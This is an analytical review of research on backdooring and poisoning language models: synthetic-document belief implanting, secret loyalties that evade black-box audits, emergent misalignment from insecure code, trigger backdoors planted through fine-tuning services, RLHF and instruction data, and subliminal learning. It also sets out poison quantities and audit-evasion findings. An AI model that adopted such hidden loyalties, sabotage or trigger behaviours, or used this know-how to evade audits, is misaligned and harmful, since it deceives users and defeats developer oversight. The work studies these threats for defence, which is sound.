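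Training on synthetic documents can also leave obvious traces in a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's next-token predictions before and after fine-tuning. On a model organism taught false facts about cakes, the method clearly picked out words related to baking. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes brought up the implanted fact in barely related conversations. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this.

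In pretraining, ordinary text would vastly outnumber the poisoned documents even if the attacker added none of it. A belief planted there might therefore leave fainter traces than one planted by fine-tuning, if the model learned it at all. A detector that works well on models fine-tuned on synthetic documents could do worse on models pretrained on poisoned data.

### What the builder still controls

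Synthetic document fine-tuning looks closer to what an outsider could do than the other techniques used to build model organisms. Its only input is text in the same form as the web pages developers already collect. The technique needs no reward signal, no edits to the weights and no examples of an assistant at work. The documents don't seem to need a prestigious source. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model believed the facts about as strongly in each case. A study from October 2026 adapts the technique to poisoned pretraining data.

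The builder still has several advantages over someone who can only publish text. The largest is control over what share of the training data the false documents make up. Slocum and colleagues found that a belief usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, in a training run that contained little else. In a pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens, 5 million would be 0.0005%. The corpus may also contain many true statements that contradict a false one, and earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that models tend to adopt the claim that appears more often. Nobody can infer from the fine-tuning result how many documents an attacker would need in pretraining.

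Builders also choose when the model sees the documents. They usually fine-tune a finished assistant on them, so no later training weakens the new belief. Text planted on the web enters during pretraining, before any post-training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists the difference between the two as an unsolved question, and notes that training a finished assistant on documents can push it back towards writing like a pretrained model. Results from fine-tuning a finished assistant could therefore overstate or understate the effect of text planted on the web.

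Researchers who build model organisms can also choose later training stages that reinforce what the documents taught. The hidden-objective model was rewarded for pursuing the planted objective and then trained to conceal it. A developer who didn't know about the poison would have no reason to add either stage, and ordinary safety training might work against the objective.

Finally, the builder can check the result and start again. Slocum and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the best. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, want builders to check whether the behaviour took hold, whether the model kept its general abilities, and whether its outputs and activations still look natural. A web author can make these checks in advance only on a substitute model.

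### Forethought's secret loyalties

An attacker with more access could avoid some of these problems. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, considers attackers such as a foreign state with skilled hackers, an employee of an AI company, or a misaligned AI system. It focuses mainly on secret loyalties, where a model covertly works for a particular person or group. The model might do this all the time or only after receiving a password. The note also considers a password that removes all of a model's safety limits, which an insider could use to plant a loyalty in a later model.

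Forethought doesn't think that these attacks could be catastrophic with today's models. The danger comes once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. The note proposes preparing for this with contests between a team that poisons a model and a team that tries to detect the poison. The attackers would get more access until they won:

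- They can insert large quantities of poisoned data at any point in training.
- They can also test their attack repeatedly against the defenders' methods.
- They can also examine the model's internals partway through training.

Even the first level gives an attacker control over timing and quantity, which a web author lacks. The other levels involve capabilities that a data-only attacker doesn't have. As a defence, Forethought favours a tamper-proof record of all training data, combined with audits and safeguards against someone swapping the released model for another. According to the note, frontier companies probably have only the audits at present.

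According to a guess in the note, black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send prompts and read the answers, could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but this could change as models get better at keeping secrets. The guess seems to apply mainly to loyalties that are always active, because the note elsewhere describes password-triggered loyalties as "very hard for audits to catch".

### Whether black-box audits would catch a loyalty

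Some evidence from later the same month supports the guess. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 transcripts from these three models and two harmless ones. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models, and classified all five correctly.

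The automated auditor's reports and scores singled out only one of the three sabotaging models. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but its summaries of thousands of conversations omitted that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored worst. One of the two missed models was trained on documents about its sabotage as well as on examples.

The saboteurs were not trained to avoid detection, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. They also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The experiment therefore supports Forethought's guess for a model that works openly against its developer, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has learned to hide a loyalty.

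Lamerton and Roger (2026) provide the main evidence against it in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician, using about 60,000 example conversations rather than documents. If a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. In some of the training conversations, the model refused because the user showed no such views or because another politician would have benefited.

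At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and almost never in other conversations. Five methods of questioning the models detected nothing when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty might exist. Telling them what kind of user triggered it did not help. When they knew which politician to ask about, the detection rate was between 0 and 17%, depending on the method and the model. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the loyal models from unmodified ones without knowing the politician.

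Lamerton and Roger's audit was a harder test than Treutlein and colleagues' in one way, because the loyalty was so narrow, but it was also much smaller, with 30 answers for each method and 20 automated conversations at each level of auditor knowledge. The loyalty was unreliable in unfamiliar settings. Even when the automated auditor knew everything about it, the behaviour appeared in only 40 to 50% of conversations with the three models, while the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. The result counts against the guess for loyalties that only a particular situation triggers, but leaves open whether an audit would catch a loyalty that is always active.

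Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, but kept the number of times the 7B model saw poisoned examples roughly constant. They then had another model rate 100 random conversations from each mix for how concerning they were.

| Poisoning rate | Loyalty appeared when it should | Conversations with the top concern rating that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
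| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Diluting the poison fourfold did not clearly weaken the loyalty, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The loyalty needed the full set of 60,000 examples to reach an attack success rate of 70%, while a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply, trained the same way on a 7B model, reached 100% within 900. An attacker who can get only a small amount of text into training would probably be limited to something much simpler than a loyalty.

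Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models, and a single flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation. But these poisoning rates are thousands of times higher than an outsider could expect in a pretraining corpus. If one document in a million were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, and the developer would have to check far more of the corpus to have a good chance of finding one.

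## Model organisms made through commercial fine-tuning services

Researchers can also build a model organism without access to the weights, by uploading example conversations to a commercial fine-tuning service. The best-known organisms made this way show emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in a February 2025 preprint. They produced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples, and in one version it appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

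### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published the later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature*. They took coding requests from the Sleeper Agents dataset, removed any mention of security, and paired each request with an answer containing only code with a security flaw, without comments or warnings.

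After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as intended. In answers to ordinary questions, it also wrote that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered harmful or illegal advice. Another model, acting as judge, rated 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

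The researchers trained other models on comparison datasets to find out which feature of the data mattered.

| Training data | Possible cause it tests | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | (main experiment) | Yes, in 20% of answers |
| Secure code | Any training on code | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | The flawed code itself | No |
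| Compliant answers to harmful requests | Loss of refusals | No |

The teaching version is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent its answers imply, since giving flawed code to someone who did not ask for it suggests malice. The insecure-code models also typically still refused openly harmful requests, so the fine-tuning did something other than remove their safety training.

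The same team got the effect from a dataset with no code in it. They told a model to be evil, had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and left that instruction out of the training file. GPT-4o models trained on the sequences gave misaligned answers mainly when the question had the same format as the training examples. Asking the insecure-code models for answers laid out as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in all of them, including some that had seemed normal before. The format acts a little like an unplanned trigger, and a tester who asks only plain questions could miss the misalignment.

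### The version with a trigger

Betley and colleagues also made backdoored models, which gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. The journal article does not give rates for this result. The training examples paired the trigger only with flawed code, yet it also caused bad behaviour on other subjects. Someone building a broad backdoor may therefore not need to write examples of every behaviour they want.

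Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) later trained a model on the same triggered dataset through OpenAI's service. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, they report that the model looked safe on a standard set of harmful requests but reliably misbehaved when they added the trigger.

Models do not always learn backdoors this easily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) used the same service (as Souly and colleagues later did with GPT-3.5 Turbo). They tried to plant a version of the Sleeper Agents coding backdoor, with a later year as the trigger. They poisoned at most 2% of their 5,000 examples, to imitate a contaminated dataset. Most of the GPT models they tested did not learn the backdoor, and GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest poisoning rate. This experiment differs from that of Betley and colleagues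 in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one difference is that Betley and colleagues designed their whole training file around the behaviour, which an outside contributor could not do.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Other groups have confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code dataset to create a misaligned model for its experiments.

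Results on open models are more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They first objected that Betley and colleagues had picked their eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the selected eight.

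Schreiber and Goldstein instead had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings. They trained each open model on insecure code and on secure code, then repeated both runs with a different random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They counted emergent misalignment only if the difference between the insecure and secure versions was statistically significant. GPT-4o showed the effect, with misbehaviour rising by 13 percentage points on the sentence openings and by 23 on a test of deception. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with only one seed.

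This seems to conflict with work that Betley and colleagues cite, which found emergent misalignment in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Training the small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar contrast in Qwen3-32B, which showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Someone who tested an attack on a small substitute model could therefore wrongly conclude that it would fail on a large one.

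Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One hypothesis is that many kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same internal features, so training that strengthens one kind strengthens the rest. In support, Miles Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after training on insecure code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each explanation rests on different data, models and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against one another. It also objects to the usual practice of reporting a single misalignment rate, which hides differences in how models are misaligned.

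### What depends on the customer's control

A model organism built through a fine-tuning service is better evidence of what outside attackers can do than one built with access to the weights, because its maker needed only text and a few settings. A customer of the service still has two large advantages over an attacker who can only add text to someone else's data.

The first advantage is control over the whole fine-tuning file. According to Betley and colleagues, Miles Wang's team found that misalignment emerged only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. A contributor to a shared dataset could hardly supply that much, which suggests that an attacker with a small share of the data could not reproduce this result. The threshold comes from one kind of data, though, and other behaviours may need much less.

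The service also trains on the customer's data last, so no later training weakens the misalignment unless the customer orders it. Wang's team greatly reduced the misalignment with a short run of further training on harmless examples, even examples from an unrelated subject. Emergent misalignment therefore looks less persistent than the original Sleeper Agents backdoors, at least when it has no trigger.

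*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three mitigations used in production. These lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but some misalignment remained and appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless prompts. A developer who tries to clean a model this way might turn an obvious fault into one that behaves like a backdoor.

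Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would help prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping in time would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32B Qwen model through training and concluded that early stopping was not a simple solution. Even in the replication, one model that had seemed safe when stopped early behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. Early stopping can help only a customer who wants to avoid misalignment, because someone building a backdoor on purpose would keep training.

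### What the provider keeps, and who can be harmed

The provider decides which models to offer and how to train them. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, for example, the company trains only a small adapter and lets customers adjust much the same settings as OpenAI does. The provider can also reject the customer's training file, test the finished model and refuse to run it.

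OpenAI can also withdraw fine-tuned models when it retires old ones. It scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Researchers who build model organisms this way can therefore lose them. They also have no access to the weights, which rules out activation probes and other methods that need them.

The main limit on harm is still that an upload changes only the customer's own copy of the model. That copy can harm other people only if the customer offers it to them, for instance as the chatbot in an app. Someone who runs such an app could make it misbehave more simply by putting bad instructions in the system prompt. A backdoor in the weights would mostly add concealment, since colleagues or testers could read the system prompt and try the app without noticing anything wrong.

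A company could also harm its users by accident if it fine-tuned a model on a badly chosen dataset and released it without knowing it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning is common in industry. An employee or contractor who prepares the training file could cause the same harm deliberately, but this attacker would not be the customer and would have less control over the fine-tuning job.

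### What the large providers allow and check

As of late 2026, customers who can still start new fine-tuning jobs with OpenAI can choose from three models in the GPT-4.1 family and must supply at least ten examples, according to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Models that pass remain available until OpenAI retires the base model, so some will still be usable after the fine-tuning service ends.

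Microsoft offers fine-tuning of several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two rounds of checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, Microsoft screens the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and refuses to deploy it if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Customers cannot change the thresholds. If a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model must also go through safety evaluations before the customer can use it.

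On Amazon Bedrock, automated tests can flag a fine-tuning job if its training data may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* advises customers who get this error to check their data against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem continues. For customers who fine-tune Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training ends.

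Thinking Machines' Tinker, which gives customers much more control over training, opened to everyone in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company had by then added Kimi K2, an open trillion-parameter model, and a tool for sending test prompts to a model during training. Customers can therefore work with models well above the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions on the use of the company's own models, including modified versions.

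Providers' checks have stopped some harmful fine-tuning jobs and missed others, as Bowen and colleagues found with OpenAI's. Tests of the finished model are also likely to miss a backdoor. However, the provider has the complete file that the customer uploaded, while auditors of most model organisms don't have the full training data.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues took advantage of that by building an auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 with access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent could read examples, form a theory about what the customer was trying to teach, and test that theory by sending the same prompts to both models. It then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged every job at or above a chosen score.

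They tested the agent on eight harmful jobs from published research, including the insecure-code dataset with and without its trigger, and on five harmless jobs. All had run on OpenAI's service. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of harmful jobs that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless jobs.

| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
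|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the file, question the models and adapt the benchmark to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless by itself, which fits the failure of black-box audits on Lamerton and Roger's loyal models. The agent learned what to try by reading the training file. In some audits of backdoored models, it found the trigger in the training examples, added it to harmful requests and saw the fine-tuned model comply. This works only if the auditor has the file and can understand it.

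The best result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, calls for some caution because the false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless jobs, so 1% is a single audit. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with every tool available dropped to 6.2%. Combining audits was more reliable. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score caught 49.4% with no false alarms, even though the agents could only read the file and question the models.

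Some of the false alarms were understandable. The agent noticed that a harmless fine-tuning job in a language with little training data had made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. The teaching version of the insecure-code data, which Betley and colleagues had used as a harmless control, could also look suspicious because a customer might use the resulting model to obtain exploits.

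Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden for a large service. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates Egler and colleagues report, the auditor would catch about 56 of the harmful jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only around one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful. The provider could send the flagged jobs to human reviewers, but could not reasonably block them all automatically.

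The auditor would also miss nearly half of the harmful jobs, and a customer whose job it stopped might try again with different data. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that more sophisticated attackers could succeed. They also think the auditor could be improved, because its investigations were short and it had no access to the models' internals, which a provider could supply.

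## Poisoned examples in other people's fine-tuning data

Someone who contributes to a dataset that another organisation trains on has much less control than a fine-tuning customer. The contributor's examples are mixed with many written by other people, and the organisation may train the model further afterwards. But a successful attack changes the model that all of the organisation's users get.

According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers build instruction-tuning datasets by joining existing datasets, having a language model write examples, or collecting them by hand. Poisoning is a particular risk when the data comes from human annotators or open-source projects.

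### Instruction data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this access in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5, an older family of Google language models, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The trigger was a film character's name. The researchers wanted the model to judge any text containing it as positive, even an insult or a threat.

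The training set held about 5,000 examples from ten tasks, so 100 poisoned examples were roughly 2% of it. After training, the 3B model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the character, on 13 tasks that were not in its training data. Its accuracy on other inputs did not suffer. These poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a human reviewer might notice. When the researchers used only correctly labelled poisoned examples, the model misjudged 55.6% of such texts with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

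The result depended heavily on training settings that a contributor does not control. Training made ten passes over the data. After two passes, the misjudgement rate was 21.4%, but stopping there would have reduced accuracy by 4.5%. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the misjudgement rate to 29.9%, with a larger loss of accuracy.

Wan and colleagues also tried to filter out the poison by discarding the examples with the highest loss (those the model predicted worst). Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the poisoned examples, and a model retrained on the rest misjudged 35.2% of the test texts. But a developer who measured the loss after six passes, when the model had already learned the poison, would have had to discard more than half of the dataset to remove half of the poisoned examples. A developer who doesn't know about the poison can't easily tell when to measure the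 loss.

A second attack was meant to make the model fail at any task, such as translation or summarising, whenever the name came up. This worked only if the poisoned examples were spread widely over the 756 training tasks. When the same number of examples was confined to two tasks, performance fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost on the same altered inputs. When they were spread over 36 tasks, it fell by at least 42.9 points. An attacker who can add to only a small part of a large collection may therefore achieve little, even with many examples.

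### Human feedback

An attacker could also work as an annotator who compares answers for RLHF. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and always marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The goal was a model that complies with any harmful request containing the trigger but refuses other harmful requests as usual.

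The first step of RLHF, training the reward model, was easy to corrupt. The researchers altered 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset. When the trigger was present, the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer of two answers fell from 75% to 44%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed about the same.

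Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the chat model took about ten times as much poisoned data. For Llama 2 models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data, which would be roughly 2,100 comparisons in this dataset. The attacker needs more because the language model writes its own answers in the second step of RLHF, so the attacker can influence it only through the prompts and the corrupted scores. In SFT, the poisoned example contains the bad answer itself. The 5% figure also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts in both steps of RLHF. Less poisoned data was enough if the model trained longer or the attacker targeted only one harmful subject.

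Many developers have since replaced or supplemented RLHF with methods such as DPO. Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied the same attack to DPO and three related methods and questioned their robustness. Because DPO has no separate reward model, it lacks the step at which Rando and Tramèr's smaller attacks failed, so their 5% figure may not apply to newer pipelines.

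### Number of examples against share of the data

The early studies mostly reported poisoning rates, which left open whether a larger dataset would protect the developer. Souly and colleagues found in pretraining experiments that the number of poisoned documents needed barely changes with scale, and tested whether this also held for fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The training data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliant answers.

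The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference as long as the poisoned examples were spread evenly through it. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those with no trigger. It also refused 93% of harmful requests with a similar but incorrect trigger, so it had learned the phrase fairly precisely.

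GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved much the same when the team trained it through OpenAI's service, though it needed more poisoned examples. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models, so the researchers could not tell why. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% once between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned, which is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

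The team then fitted equations to these results. For a dataset of *n* examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a given success rate grew roughly as log(log *n*). In the equation for Llama, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only three or four. The researchers warn that many different equations would fit about as well, so the exact form means little, but the raw results also show that the number needed depends only weakly on dataset size.

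A contributor still could not be sure how many examples to supply, because the number needed depends on the learning rate. For the German backdoor, passing 80% took 20 examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

The order of the data also mattered. Clean examples hardly weakened the backdoor when they were mixed in with the poisoned ones, but they did when they came afterwards. When the poisoned examples came first, continued training on up to 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate on Llama close to zero. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack failed if the learning rate fell towards zero at the end of training, as it does in many real runs. Developers normally shuffle a dataset, which is the best of these arrangements for the attacker within one training stage, but later stages are more of a problem.

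Souly and colleagues tested one such later stage on two GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they continued training the models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Like real safety training, the examples directly taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to target. A developer who didn't know that their model had learned to write flawed code when triggered would need luck to choose the right kind of training.

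### Larger models and harder behaviours

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison in one attack and somewhat harder in the other. Bowen and colleagues objected that this comparison covered only three models, none above 11 billion parameters, and lacked a statistical analysis. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same lightly poisoned datasets, in addition to the GPT models they tested through OpenAI's service.

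The researchers used three kinds of poison. The first was compliant answers to harmful requests. The second was answers hostile to Joe Biden, meant to simulate a developer collecting slanted news articles by mistake. The first two had no trigger. The third was their version of the Sleeper Agents coding backdoor. They compared models by measuring how much each model's score for the bad behaviour rose during training.

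Larger models were significantly more susceptible overall and picked up harmful behaviour after less exposure, though one family, Gemma 2, probably showed the reverse. The evidence that larger models learn faster was only suggestive for the coding backdoor, which matters most here because it was the only one of the three cases with a trigger. The researchers trained all of the open models through small adapters and did not test whether the trend holds when training changes every weight. The *ToxScreen* experiments are another reason not to predict a particular model's susceptibility from its size, because a 70B model was one of two that barely learned a backdoor most others picked up.

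If the trend holds, it helps explain why extra clean data protects so little. Larger models usually train on larger datasets, which dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues point out that their results, combined with those of Bowen and colleagues, imply that poisoning will get easier as models and datasets grow.

The behaviour the attacker wants to teach probably matters more than either. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for political bias at poisoning rates too low for most of the GPT models to learn the coding backdoor.

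| Planted behaviour | Size of the dataset | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging texts that mention a name as positive (Wan and colleagues) | About 5,000 | 100 | 92.8% misjudged |
| Answering in German after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 | Success rate above 80% |
| Flawed code in a given year (Bowen and colleagues) | 5,000 | Up to 100 | Most GPT models did not learn it |
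| Complying with any harmful request, planted through RLHF (Rando and Tramèr) | About 42,500 comparisons | About 2,100 | Backdoor reached the chat model |

The models and training settings differ from row to row, so the table gives only a rough ranking of the behaviours. A hundred examples can attach a simple reaction to a fixed phrase, but they were not reliably enough to train a model to notice a date and then write working code with a hidden flaw. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, a more complex behaviour, needed 60,000 examples.

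### Coding agents and poisoned checkpoints

A backdoor in a coding agent could do more damage than one in a chatbot, since the agent runs commands on its user's machine. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (November 2026), describes how attackers could hijack such agents through the supply chain for post-training. The paper considers developers who download a dataset or a model checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from elsewhere. If either is poisoned, the resulting agent could run an attacker's code.

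An attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't control the training. The developer sets the learning rate and dilutes the poisoned examples with any other data they add. Someone who supplies a poisoned checkpoint has already trained the backdoor into it, with all the freedom of a researcher building a model organism. A successful attack through a checkpoint is therefore no evidence that an attacker who could only edit the dataset would have succeeded.

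In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent without any poisoned training data, but this attack requires direct access to the weights. The study also found that frontier AI agents can detect the tampering by spotting anomalous edits in the weights. A backdoor learned from data would not leave that particular trace, because ordinary training makes small changes throughout the model or its adapter.

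ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* tests three ways to compromise the training of AI agents. The most direct is to add fine-tuning examples that pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that an attacker could do this in practice by contributing examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust.

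### Subliminal learning

The attacks above all put the bad behaviour, or at least a slanted judgement, into the training examples, where a careful reader might find it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the examples contain nothing for a reader to find. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a number. A student model trained on the numbers then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

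The main limit Cloud and colleagues found was that the teacher and the student had to come from the same base model. The trait did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. They also offered a theoretical explanation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises. If both models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, each training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

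Later work has found exceptions, though mostly weak ones:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with OLMo and Qwen models, using each as the teacher for the other, and found no transfer in either direction.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
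- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* studied pretrained models that had not yet become assistants. It found that the effect does not strictly require the two models to share their starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two findings on this. Draganov and colleagues passed preferences across families through filtered natural-language text, and Shah and colleagues found that traits transferred to a different model less readily through numbers than through prose. The same-model limit therefore applies best to the number sequences that first made the effect famous.

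Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is, even within one model family. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained a small adapter of the right size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* concludes instead that the effect does not need adapters. The two studies used different kinds of model, which may explain the conflict.

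In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on number sequences the teacher generated. The sequences contained no names or French, but the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had never trained on.

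The result is striking, but the backdoor is weak, and the researchers had more to work with than a contributor would. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the finished text. Dubiński and colleagues also got some transfer from finished text alone, but they used a different teacher and 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

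To exploit the effect, an attacker would usually need to run the model that the developer is about to train. An outsider can do this with an open model, whose weights anyone can download, but not with a company's unreleased model. Accidental spread may be a greater risk than a deliberate attack, because many developers train models on text written by other models. Dubiński and colleagues worry that misaligned behaviour could spread this way without anybody noticing.

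### How realistic the access is

Researchers have studied this kind of access less than web poisoning, as Souly and colleagues note, so the case for taking it seriously rests largely on how few poisoned examples an attack needs. A contractor who writes training examples could produce a hundred in the normal course of the job. Members of the public can also contribute to some datasets, including Super-NaturalInstructions, which is open to task submissions from anyone and which Wan and colleagues poisoned in their experiments. Contributors to a public dataset can check whether their examples are still in it, so they know more than a web author does about a company's private corpus, but they may never find out who trains on the dataset.

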